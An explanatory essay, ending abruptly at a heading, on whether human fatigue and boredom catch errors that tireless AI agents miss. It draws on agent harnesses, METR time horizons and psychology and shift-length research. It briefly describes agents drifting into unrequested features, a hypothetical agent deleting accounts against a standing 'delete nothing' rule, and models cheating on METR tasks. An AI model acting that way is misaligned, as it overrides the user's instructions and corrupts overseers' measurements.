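# Do human fatigue and boredom serve safety functions that tireless AI agents lack?

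## The question and the background it needs

A programmer moving a company's customer records to a new database stops work at six. The next morning, after a night's sleep, she rereads what she wrote before adding to it. An AI agent given the same task at six can work through the night. By morning it may have finished the job well or spent twelve hours building on a misreading of the old records that the programmer would have caught on rereading.

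The need for rest may be a safeguard as well as the drawback employers usually consider it. If people catch some errors because they get tired, get bored or stop at the end of the working day, an AI agent that never stops will miss those errors, and anyone who puts one in charge of a database needs to supply another safeguard. However, tired people make mistakes and colleagues who take over half-finished work misunderstand it, so an agent that avoids both problems may be safer than a person.

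### How a long-running agent works

A long-running agent is an AI model that works towards a goal for hours or days, choosing and taking actions in a loop with little human input. The model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file or copy a record on its own. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model text, runs its tools and controls when the model continues, restarts or stops.

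In the database task, the harness first sends the model the user's instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model returns a tool call, a short structured request to run a command or open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model for the next tool call. This repeats, often for thousands of rounds, until the model returns an answer without a tool call, the harness reaches a limit on time or text, or a person steps in. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a harness of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. Each agent had a command line and a file editor inside a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer without internet access, and a gateway carried requests between the sandbox and the model.

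Nothing in this loop wears out. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and they normally stay the same throughout a run, so the same model answers the first request and the five-thousandth. The text it receives does change. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Noqta, a tutorial site, lists a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 200,000 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

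Long runs overflow even the larger context window. The harness can then use compaction, which replaces the older part of the working text with a summary so the same run can continue, or a context reset, which clears all the working text and starts a fresh instance from a written handoff note. Either method may lose important details from earlier in the run, so an agent's performance can decline overnight without anything resembling tiredness.

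### How long agents run in late 2026

One of the best-documented long runs lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Over those 11 days, dozens of agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anthropic describes the work as largely autonomous, with human mathematical input limited to one researcher's occasional instructions about which part to finish next. The agents wrote 13 million lines of code and produced about six billion tokens. Even divided among a hundred agents, that would be about 60 million tokens each, or sixty times what a one-million-token context window holds.

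In November the company reported a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. Their head start was a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results that the August agents had already proved.

Both runs had a great advantage over the database task because Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so the agents could not unknowingly spend a week building on a false step. Still, the first attempts at the August run failed. The agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They recovered only when the researchers moved them to a platform with a shared record of what they had proved and what was ready to try next, a fix that involved no rest.

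Ordinary software work offers fewer such checks, and the evidence about it is thinner. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story from July, quotes Silas Alberti, head of research at the software company Cognition, on leaving Claude Fable 5 to work while he slept. He said it was still making progress after eight hours, whereas earlier models had stayed on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour". Because a vendor chose and published this story, it is evidence that companies now run agents overnight, but much weaker evidence of how often the results are good. Anthropic also ran an experiment, published in August, that gave each of several swarms of agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game.

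How long an agent runs is different from how hard a task it can finish. The usual measure of how hard a task an agent can finish comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expressly says that this is not the time an agent can work alone, though readers often take it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

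By May 2026 the highest figure on METR's page was for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data, gives it a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. The model therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person two working days, and reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about three hours. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who leaves an agent with two days' work and plans to use the result without reading it.

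The figures are also imprecise. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and the 95% confidence interval around the 17.4 hours runs from 8.5 to 55.1. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take an earlier model's 12-hour figure literally. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human timings shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimate can also depend on how cheating is counted. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures and more than 270 when it counted them as successes, and it endorsed neither figure.

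On 20 November, METR published its most recent measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the new tests of AI systems that models designed for them useful. A day later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's curve with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

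Agents can thus run for much longer than the evidence supports trusting them unsupervised, and their weakness is judgment. When the programmer rereads her work, she decides whether her plan still makes sense, which looks more like judgment than coding.

### The claim that agents lack a safeguard

The claim that tirelessness is itself a danger appears mostly in essays. In *Agents don't get tired. That's the problem*, zarpa-cat writes in the voice of an AI agent that maintains a daily news digest. At three in the morning, after several rounds of work, the agent was about to add a button for producing a digest on demand, although the service already delivered one at the hour each user had chosen. A human developer would have been heading for bed by then. zarpa-cat argues that exhaustion "forces a pause where judgment can cut in", and that an agent without it keeps making small, individually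 reasonable additions until the product is no longer coherent.

In *The Co-Worker Who Never Stops*, Hoque worries instead about the effect on the person using the AI. Hoque had been working since six in the morning and by half past seven in the evening felt guilty about leaving an AI system idle. Hoque argues that colleagues who tire give one another permission to stop, which a machine never does.

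These essays show that people make the claim, but they are not evidence for it. Neither author measures an error that fatigue prevented, and their own stories don't fit the claim well. The agent in zarpa-cat's account dropped the button after comparing it with a one-sentence description of the product's purpose, not because it was tired. Hoque was tired, noticed it, and typed another prompt anyway.

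### Goal drift and single mistakes

The unwanted button is a small example of goal drift, in which an agent or person gradually comes to pursue something other than the goal that was set. Drift differs from a single mistake. If the agent moving the customer records swaps day and month in every date, it is still pursuing the right goal but has got one step wrong. A test or a careful reader can find the fault by looking at that step.

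Suppose the agent notices duplicate customers and merges them, then tidies the addresses, and by four in the morning is deleting accounts that look inactive. Every command may run without error, and each follows plausibly from the one before, but the user asked only for a move. Someone has to compare the current work with the original request to see what has gone wrong. If the user also gave a standing rule, an instruction that should hold for the whole task, such as "delete nothing until I confirm", the deletions break that rule too. If the user had changed the request at midnight, an agent that followed the new one would not be drifting.

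The August run on Fermat's Last Theorem had a check against each kind of failure. Lean checked every step, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem the agents had proved matched the statement in Lean's main community library. Few jobs have a goal written precisely enough for that second check. In everyday use, "drift" also has a broader meaning. Anthropic's story about Cognition uses the word for sessions in which earlier models lost track of the task. It also mentions a database migration that a model completed but introduced subtle bugs into. By the definition here, those bugs were mistakes, because the model was still doing the job it had been given.

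### What a human stop may do

Several things about the programmer's evening at home might protect her work, and anyone who wants to give an agent the same protection has to know which of them matter.

Towards six, she may stop because she has read the same line three times, or because she is bored with an approach that is getting nowhere. Fatigue and boredom are examples of stopping signals, things inside a worker that prompt it to stop or switch without being told. Such a signal is useful only if it tends to come when stopping is a good idea and the worker heeds it.

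Rest may also restore her ability. People who watch a screen for rare events, as radar operators do, detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and a break might reverse it. A model with fixed weights doesn't recover through rest in this way, although an agent with a crowded context window may work better after the harness clears it.

The next morning, the programmer takes a fresh look at her code. She comes to it as a reader and can see what she wrote instead of what she meant to write. A colleague who is new to the work, even a tired one, can provide the same fresh look through a handoff. A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work and responsibility for it to another person or instance.

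Finally, after the night she may no longer feel committed to her plan. After ten hours on one design she has reasons to defend it, and she may make a fixation error, holding on to a wrong account of a situation despite evidence against it. A fresh look alone does not guarantee that she will give up the plan, because she could spot the flaw at nine in the morning and still spend the day patching around it.

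Engineers have built substitutes, each meant to serve one or another of these functions. A stopping rule in the harness, such as a limit on hours or spending, replaces the signal, though a crude limit takes no account of how the work is going. Forced reflection is a scheduled step in which the agent must compare its work and direction with the original goal. It is meant to provide the fresh look, but the model still has all its earlier reasoning in its context. A context reset removes that reasoning, but the handoff note may bring it back. A review gate has another model or a person take the fresh look, and work cannot continue until they approve it. A checkpoint is a saved state to which work can be returned if an error is found later. It detects nothing itself, but it makes it easier to act on what the other measures find.

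### Three tests

When fatigue or boredom makes a person stop working, the stop counts as a safety function that agents are missing only if it catches errors, catches more errors than it causes, and doesn't already occur in agents.

The first needs a comparison of similar work with and without the stop, because errors found after a break might have been found anyway. The second needs a count of the errors a stop introduces as well as those it exposes, and anecdotes tend to leave out the former. If a change of shift exposes five errors but introduces six through misunderstanding, it does harm on balance, even though people will remember the five as successes. The errors also need to be weighted by severity, since one deleted database does more harm than many misspelt names.

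On the third question, some agents evidently do stop unprompted, often enough for engineers to try to counter it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, has advice on "early stopping", in which the model ends its turn before the work is done, and on "caution that builds up". In the November run on Fermat's Last Theorem, Martin reports, the harness sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. Stopping early when the work is going well doesn't make an agent safer, so the safety question is whether its stops tend to come when something has gone wrong.

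## Fatigue and boredom as signals to stop or switch

Psychologists disagree about what mental fatigue is, and whether people tend to stop when something has gone wrong depends partly on the answer. Some think hard thinking uses up a limited resource. Others think fatigue is a running estimate of what a person gives up by carrying on, and that no resource runs out.

### Two accounts of mental fatigue

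According to ego depletion, the best-known resource account, self-control uses a limited store of energy, perhaps blood glucose, and performance drops as the store empties. Fatigue would then indicate how much energy is left. The programmer would be as tired after ten hours of sound work as after ten hours of building on a mistake, because both draw on the same store.

Nobody has convincingly identified the fuel that mental effort supposedly uses up. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, point out that vision makes some of the brain's largest demands on glucose. If glucose were the fuel, recognising faces should be more tiring than multi-digit arithmetic, but everyday experience suggests the opposite. They also cite several meta-analyses that challenge the experiments behind ego depletion. Schüttengruber and Freund (2022), in *The Role of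 Subjective Expectations for Exhaustion and Recovery*, report that people who have just done a supposedly depleting task can keep going if someone gives them a reason to, which is also hard to explain if they have run out of fuel.

In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013), Kurzban, Myers and two colleagues proposed a different explanation. The mental systems behind deliberate thought can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them for one task means giving up their next-best use, a loss economists call an opportunity cost. The researchers argue that the feeling of effort is the conscious result of weighing this loss against the benefits of the task. The feeling leads the person to put less into the task, and performance falls.

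*Possible explanations for opportunity costs of feeling too exhausted to do anything*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which the resource and opportunity-cost accounts of fatigue make different predictions. Someone has worked for eight hours and knows from experience that they will be too tired to do anything useful at home. Their employer offers to let them leave three hours early tomorrow if they work two more hours now. The person cannot do the extra work if a resource has run out, but they can if fatigue reflects the alternatives, because staying is now their best option. Nobody ran this as an experiment, but the findings on incentives point towards the opportunity-cost prediction.

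André, Audiffren and Baumeister (2019) defend a revised form of the resource account in *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control*. They accept that people weigh costs and benefits when deciding how hard to try, but argue that long and demanding work also reduces the capacity to try. In their model, the resource is the connectivity of a brain network, which weakens with heavy use and takes time to recover. *When do we experience effort?*, a philosophy paper published in January 2026, rejects the cost-signal view outright.

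This dispute has limited bearing on the safety claim, because neither explanation ties fatigue directly to whether the work is correct. If fatigue comes from a brain network weakening with use, it would build up whether the code was right or wrong. If it reflects an opportunity cost, it depends on how well the worker thinks the work is going, and the worker may be mistaken.

### What feeds the signal

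On the opportunity-cost account, fatigue should grow when the current task becomes less rewarding or when an alternative would be more rewarding. One alternative, daydreaming, is always available. *Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, explains that Kurzban's model treats daydreaming as a rival activity with an instant reward. Hard tasks leave less room for it, so their opportunity cost is higher. The model treats tiredness from lack of sleep as separate, so it would not explain everything the programmer felt if she worked until three in the morning.

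How hard the task is and how long it has lasted also matter. *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest* presents evidence that people keep accumulated strain within limits by adjusting the length of an effort as they go, rather than planning it fully in advance.

Even the name of an activity may affect how tiring it feels. Schüttengruber and Freund imagine a music teacher who finds it relaxing to play a song for friends and tiring to play the same song in class the next day. They argue that people expect work to exhaust them and therefore watch for signs of exhaustion while working. The evidence is preliminary, but if they are right, a person can feel ready to stop because an activity is labeled "work".

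### The leaving rule

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out a rule for when an animal should give up one source of reward for another. An animal that feeds in separate patches should leave its current patch when its rate of return there falls to the average for the whole habitat, counting travel time between patches. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* lists humans, monkeys, seals and even plants among the organisms whose behaviour fits this rule.

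Suppose a task yields 12/(1 + t) units of value per hour after t hours of work. The rate is 12 at the start, 6 after one hour and 4 after two. The alternatives yield a steady 3 units per hour. The worker should switch when 12/(1 + t) = 3, which gives t = 3 hours. Over a five-hour afternoon, switching after three hours yields about 22.6 units in total, compared with 20.3 for switching after one hour and 21.5 for staying all five.

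For the same task, the right time to leave would be after two hours if the alternatives yielded 4 units an hour, and after five hours if they yielded 2. The programmer's urge to go home may therefore depend more on what is waiting for her there than on the state of her code.

People and animals also tend to leave too late. According to *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, most studies in rodents, monkeys and humans find that subjects stay longer than the rule prescribes. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, people kept searching displays with few rewards left, although the experimenters had warned them that trying to find them all would hurt their results.

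People doing mental work also time their switches well in some ways and badly in others. In *Discretionary Task Interleaving* (Payne, Duggan and Neth, 2007), participants divided their time between two sets of letters and tried to make as many words as possible. They rightly gave more time to the more productive set. But after finding their last word, they waited longer before leaving the poorer set, and the ease of the other task had little apparent effect on when they switched.

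### Fatigue as the value of rest

An opportunity-cost theory has to specify which alternatives count and why they become more attractive over time. Agrawal and colleagues do this with two kinds of activity that sacrifice reward now for better choices later. They propose that fatigue signals the value of thinking offline and boredom signals the value of exploring.

Their model of fatigue starts from a finding in rats. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, fire when the animal is in a particular place. When the rat rests, these cells often fire again in sequence, as though it were running a route. Agrawal and colleagues treat this replay as a computation that works out the consequences of what the animal has already learned. It improves later choices, but the animal cannot run and replay at the same time. They write the net value of one replay as:

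γ^τ × B − (1 − γ^τ) × V

B is the improvement in future reward that the replay should bring. It depends on how much the replay would improve the animal's choice in some situation and how often the animal expects to be in that situation. V is the expected value of acting immediately. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and τ is the time a replay takes compared with an action. When the expression is positive, rest is worth more than action, and Agrawal and colleagues propose that people experience this as fatigue.

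The speed of replay in rats gives an estimate of about 0.04 for τ. If γ is 0.9 and acting at once is worth 10 units, pausing for one replay reduces that value by only about 0.04 units, so a very small improvement would justify the pause.

The model was tested on a simulated agent that had to find a reward on a grid. The agent did not replay during its first attempt, when it had no experience to replay. It then replayed a great deal, and stopped once it knew the route well enough to follow it automatically. It replayed less on an easier grid, which fits the common finding that hard tasks are more tiring.

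If this is what fatigue is for, it offers limited protection against error, because replay uses only what the worker already believes. A programmer who has misread the date format in the old records could think through her plan during a rest and notice that two of its steps conflict, but she would have to look at the records again to discover the misreading. The model also predicts little fatigue in work that someone has mastered, which is the work people do with the least deliberation.

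### Boredom as the value of looking elsewhere

To explain boredom, Agrawal and colleagues add the value of information to the ordinary reward from an action. In their example, one option always gives a reward of 1. The other option's reward starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 each round with equal probability. After two rounds unobserved, the second option has a 25% chance of giving more than 1, and after 16 rounds the chance is about 40%. Trying it takes one round and could improve every later choice, so at some point trying it becomes worthwhile. On this account, boredom rises as uncertainty about the unobserved option grows.

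This is the closest the theory comes to a safety function, since it prompts someone settled in a routine to check whether the world has changed. However, the uncertainty is about the neglected option. In the model, further information about the current task has no value, because the worker believes she already knows that task fully. A programmer bored with the migration would feel drawn to another project, or perhaps another method, rather than to rereading what she had written.

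Bench and Lench (2013) argue in *On the Function of Boredom* that emotional responses fade as someone pursues a goal, and that boredom then prompts the person to take up a different one. This could safeguard against persisting with a pointless project, but it could also make someone abandon tedious work that is necessary, such as comparing old and new customer records line by line.

### What bored people do in experiments

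*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) tested the link between boredom and information in three experiments with Princeton students. In the first, 25 students played 24 games in which they predicted a series of numbers between 0 and 100. In some games, the numbers clustered around an average that the students could learn. In others, the numbers were random, and in the rest, the screen displayed each number before the student predicted it. Students found the games that displayed the answers the most boring, the random games less boring, and the learnable games the least boring.

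In the second experiment, 20 students could quit a game whenever they liked and start another. They received a bonus for accurate predictions, so the games that displayed the answers paid best. Yet the students spent the most time on the learnable games, and they quit the games that displayed the answers about as soon as they quit the random ones.

In the third, 40 students spent 20 minutes choosing between two simulated slot machines, knowing what task would come next. Those who expected an entertaining video found the slot machines more boring than those who expected to count words in an article on typography, even though nobody could skip ahead to the video. Students who were more bored also explored the less familiar machine more, but only in games with several choices left. Their choices also became more random, so not all of this exploration was a deliberate search for information.

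Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, examined how people weigh boredom against effort. Students in Sydney made 60 choices between pairs of tasks. The three tasks were adding 1 to each of four digits shown in turn, the harder task of adding 3 to each, and doing nothing for ten seconds. The analysis covered 49 students who took part online and 51 who came to a laboratory and handed over their phones.

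Both groups chose the harder sums more often when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was the easier sums. People avoid effort, but many will accept some to escape boredom. The odds of choosing the more demanding option were 2.55 times as high in the laboratory as online, which fits the opportunity-cost account because students at home had more things they could do instead. The two groups signed up separately, in different months, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. The alternative had no detectable effect on how accurately students did the sums they chose.

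Other experiments suggest that bored people are not very selective about what they switch to. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* reports that participants learned to avoid the more monotonous of two options, both in a laboratory and online. Dolan (2025), in *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences*, describes three experiments in which bored people were more likely to choose something new even when it was unpleasant. *Boredom and curiosity* compares boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for something in particular.

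Boredom, like hunger, can be satisfied in many ways, which makes it an unreliable safeguard. A bored programmer might reread her work, but she might just as easily watch a video or add a feature nobody requested, like the on-demand button in zarpa-cat's story. Boredom would then be a cause of goal drift.

### Whether the signal detects errors

Geana's students were most bored when every answer they gave could be correct, and less bored in random games where they kept missing. Their boredom depended on how much they could still learn. Trudel, Risko and colleagues similarly describe boredom as a sign that a person's mental engagement has moved away from its best level, in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*. But someone can be fully engaged in work that is wrong, so neither theory predicts that the programmer will be bored while she is enjoying an elegant design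 that rests on a misread field.

The leaving rule has the same weakness, because a worker can apply it only to the return she perceives. In the earlier example, suppose she believes she is progressing twice as fast as she is. She sets 24/(1 + t) equal to 3 and stays for seven hours instead of three. If her work is worthless but looks sound, she leaves after three hours, just as she would if it were good. She may spot the mistake when she comes back, but a fixed three-hour limit would have given her the same chance.

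The signal can help when the trouble is visible. If every test fails and an hour of changes makes no difference, continuing no longer seems worthwhile, and the worker has a reason to try something else. This helps protect against dead ends, though less than it could because people tend to stay too long. It does not protect against errors that leave the work looking as if it is going well, which are the ones that most need a safeguard.

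### Lapses, shortcuts and risks

Boredom also does harm while the person stays at the task. *Inattention over time-on-task* (Drody, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which participants did a monotonous attention task and could play an unrelated video lecture whenever they wanted. During the session, boredom rose by 30 to 38%, depending on the condition, and the share of participants with the video on rose from about 18% to 37%. Reported effort fell by 11 to 23%, and the proportion of targets they caught fell by 9 to 16%. Because these measures all changed together, the experiment cannot establish how much of the decline boredom caused.

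Drody and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 166 students had to press a key whenever a letter matched the one before it. The experimenters told some of the students that they could leave early if they did well. The median student in that group had the video on for 15 of the 468 trials, compared with about 212 in the group given ordinary instructions. Higher motivation slowed the growth in video use and the decline in performance. This supports the opportunity-cost account. It also means that boredom is most harmful where people see little reason to care about the result, as they may when checking routine records.

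*A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* attributes a notable part of the decline in performance over time to boredom and connects boredom with lapses of attention. Zakay's review, *Psychological time as information* (2014), links boredom to poorer thinking and perception, reduced effort, lower job satisfaction and drug use. Much of this evidence is correlational, and some of it concerns people prone to boredom in general rather than people bored at a given moment.

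Fatigue can affect decisions before it affects accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues describe a six-hour experiment by Blain and colleagues in which participants did either easy or hard mental tasks. Every half hour, they also chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. Accuracy on the main tasks held steady in both groups, but the group with hard tasks increasingly chose the smaller, sooner rewards. A programmer in that state might still write correct code but be more willing to skip a backup. This example is an inference, because the experiment tested choices about rewards and not shortcuts at work.

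Danckert and Gopal (2024) call it a myth that boredom breeds creativity, a benefit some people expect to make up for these costs. They cite what they consider a strong refutation by Nettinga and colleagues.

None of these studies shows that people catch errors at work when boredom makes them reassess what they are doing. The experiments recorded how bored people felt, when they switched, what they chose and how well they performed. The workplace studies that Agrawal and colleagues cite found employees reading novels or writing letters to relieve boredom, and higher staff turnover where work was boring. A direct test would be to plant known errors in people's work and compare how many they found after stopping out of boredom with how many they found after being interrupted at a random time. If the numbers were the same, any benefit would come from the interruption itself rather than from boredom.

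## What rest breaks and limits on hours do to errors

A break can reduce errors by restoring a tired worker or by giving the worker a fresh look at the task. Only the fresh look could help an AI agent, so evidence that rest restores people doesn't show that an agent loses anything by working without breaks. Most studies of breaks and working hours measure the two effects together, and in some of them a second person also takes over while the first one rests.

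### How attention fades during a watch

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised, in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Because of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, Mackworth recommended limiting such monitoring to 30 minutes at a time.

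*A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 71% more targets after three hours on a task, although their reactions had slowed by only 5.2%. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, rest periods restore vigilance at least partly. Rewards also help, but only briefly.

It is less clear what rest restores. Observers who miss more targets may have become worse at telling a target from a harmless signal, or less willing to report a target. Some researchers attribute much of the decline in detection to the second change. That change can happen even if a person isn't tired, because someone who has checked 500 harmless records in a row has some reason to expect the next to be harmless too.

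Researchers also dispute whether the decrement matters in real jobs. Laboratory volunteers know that nobody will be hurt if they miss something. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 papers on the decrement but only four that studied it in real work. In one of the four, airport screeners who worked for up to an hour, with the option of a break, caught as many simulated threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes.

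Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the screening mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. Two specialists, from a pool of 360, read each woman's images independently. The share of cancers they detected did not change over sessions of up to 200 readings without a break of at least 20 minutes. They raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th reading. Their average reading time also fell, from 73.7 seconds per woman to 55.1.

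After a break, these specialists were slower and more suspicious but did not find more cancers. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the gap between those two recall rates would mean 28,400 unnecessary recalls. The researchers suggest that the specialists' ability stayed constant while their threshold for suspicion rose during a session, and that a break partly reset it. The pattern also appeared in the half of the trial where the two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, so the order of the cases doesn't explain it.

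This is some of the best evidence on what a fresh start does in skilled work, and it is discouraging. But the specialists chose when to stop, perhaps when they needed to, so the results do not show what would happen if a hospital banned breaks. They also came back to a new woman's images, whereas the programmer comes back to her own code.

The harm from lower suspicion may also depend on how suspicious a reader is initially. In an observational study of 610,104 women in Norway, reviewed by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, false recalls fell by 19% over the first 100 cases in a session, but the number of cancers detected also fell by about 5%.

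### Accidents and time since the last break

Breaks look more effective in factory records. Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003), in *Rest breaks and accident risk*, examined three years of accident records from a large engineering company. Over two hours of continuous work, the risk of an accident was 2.08 times as high in the last half hour as in the first half hour (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 2.43). Breaks of 10, 15 and 45 minutes all brought the risk back to near its starting level. If workers had been running low on something that takes time to replenish, the 45-minute break should have helped more than the 10-minute one.

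Three years later, some of the same researchers tried to repeat the result using 4,645 injuries among about 4,250 shift workers in the same industry (Tucker, Lombardi and colleagues, 2006, *The Impact of Rest Breaks on Temporal Trends in Injury Risk*). Risk rose from the first half hour after a break to the second, then stayed roughly level or fell. Interviews with 407 people who had hurt their hands in a variety of jobs showed the same early rise and plateau. The steady climb in the first study may have been peculiar to that plant, where machines largely set the pace and the routine never varied.

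Tucker and colleagues doubt that fatigue explains either pattern. The rise was the same on morning, afternoon and night shifts, which counts against sleepiness. They suggest monotony, stress or risk-taking instead. They also suggest that people may work with deliberate care just after a break but be unable to keep it up. If so, breaks would help more by giving people a fresh look than by letting them recover, but the two effects cannot be separated using injury records. The records also have gaps. Reported injuries fell sharply in the last half hour of some shifts, probably because workers did not want to fill in forms in their free time.

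Professional drivers are a better test because some of their breaks from driving involve other work. *Exploring Monitoring Systems Data for Driver Distraction and Drowsiness Research* summarises a study of 97 drivers in which breaks counteracted the effect of time at the wheel, whether the driver rested or did another job. The rate of safety incidents was up to 50% lower in the first hour after a break than in the last hour before it. A change of task therefore seems to help even without rest. However, an earlier study of 98 drivers found that incidents peaked in the first hour of driving, so starting again also carries risks.

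The effects of a break don't last long. In *The impact of rest breaks on subjective fatigue in physicians*, doctors at a Vienna hospital rated their own tiredness through the working day. They felt less tired in the half hour after a break, but 60 to 90 minutes after it they felt as tired as before.

### Shorter hospital shifts

Hospitals have tested limits on working hours in randomised trials. In 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published a trial in intensive care that compared a traditional schedule for interns, with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more, with one that capped shifts at about 16 hours. Interns made 36% more serious medical errors on the traditional schedule. This would be strong evidence that shortening long shifts prevents errors if the result had held up elsewhere.

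Later studies did not consistently replicate this result. *ICU Resident Shift Length and Effect on Patient Safety* (Wolfe, 2020) contrasts it with the later FIRST trial, which found no difference in patient outcomes. FIRST assigned 117 American surgical training programmes either to the standard limits on shift length or to flexible rules that waived them. About 9% of patients died or had a serious complication under both sets of rules. The iCOMPARE trial made a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programmes, and deaths within 30 days were no worse under the flexible rules.

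Those two trials tested something different from the 2004 one. Both groups in each trial had the same weekly limit of 80 hours, so the flexible rules mostly changed how residents (doctors in specialist training) divided their hours into shifts. Counting deaths and complications also misses many errors, because nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many of a resident's mistakes before they reach a patient, and many others do no lasting harm. Residents could easily make more or fewer errors without the death rate changing.

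A larger trial by Landrigan's team did count errors, and found the opposite of their earlier result. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of schedule in six American children's intensive care units. Observers watched the residents at work and reviewed patients' charts. Residents made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts and 79.0 on the longer ones. The raw rate was 23% higher on the shorter shifts, and the relative risk in the trial's statistical model was 1.53.

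The shorter shifts did leave residents more alert. *Limiting On-Call Hours Improves Resident-Physicians' Neurobehavioral Performance* (Abraham and Gipsman, 2021) summarises a multicentre trial in which residents who mostly worked 16 hours or less had fewer lapses of attention, reacted faster and felt less sleepy than those on shifts of 24 hours or more. Something else in the new schedules must have outweighed the benefit of greater alertness.

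Heavier workloads are the leading explanation for the extra errors on shorter shifts. In the 2020 trial, each resident looked after an average of 8.8 patients on the shorter shifts and 6.7 on the longer ones. When a hospital cuts shifts without hiring enough extra staff, fewer residents are on duty to share the patients. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, Landrigan said workload "was a major component" of the errors. HealthDay's *Serious Resident Errors Increase When Extended ICU Shifts Are Cut* (2020) adds that the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per resident. They made that adjustment afterwards, and workloads had not been randomised, so it cannot prove that workload caused the increase. The adjusted results also don't show that shorter shifts reduced errors.

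Shorter shifts also mean more changes of shift, and at each one a doctor hands unfinished care to someone who knows the patient less well. The trials could not measure the harm from these extra handoffs separately, because every schedule that shortened shifts also added them. They measured the combined effect of better-rested doctors, heavier workloads and more handoffs. Workload and handoffs have counterparts in AI agents, but tiredness does not. A company that replaced one long agent run with several short ones would therefore add handoffs without gaining any benefit from rest.

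### Coming back to a goal

Laboratory studies can better separate the effect of a fresh look from the effect of rest. In *Brief and Rare Mental "Breaks" Keep You Focused* (2011), Ariga and Lleras proposed that people stop noticing a goal they hold constantly in mind, much as they stop noticing the feel of their clothes. If so, briefly dropping the goal and taking it up again should renew it, even without rest.

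In one experiment, 84 people watched for occasional short lines in a stream of longer ones. Some memorised a set of digits beforehand and, twice during the task, responded to digits on the screen. Their detection rate held steady, while it fell among people who did the task without this diversion. It also fell among people who memorised the same digits but did not have to respond to any until the end, so remembering the digits did not by itself prevent the decline.

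Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted a vigilance task with either complete rest or another activity, and people performed best after complete rest. If breaks helped only because people then returned to the goal, switching tasks should have helped just as much. The result suggests that recovery is the main benefit, although it does not rule out a smaller benefit from returning to the goal.

Even at its strongest, the finding by Ariga and Lleras covers only errors made by people who know the goal but attend to it less well. In goal drift, the worker is attentive but is pursuing the wrong goal. A diversion might prompt the programmer to ask why she is merging duplicate customers, but nobody in these experiments had drifted from the task in that way.

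### Setting a problem aside

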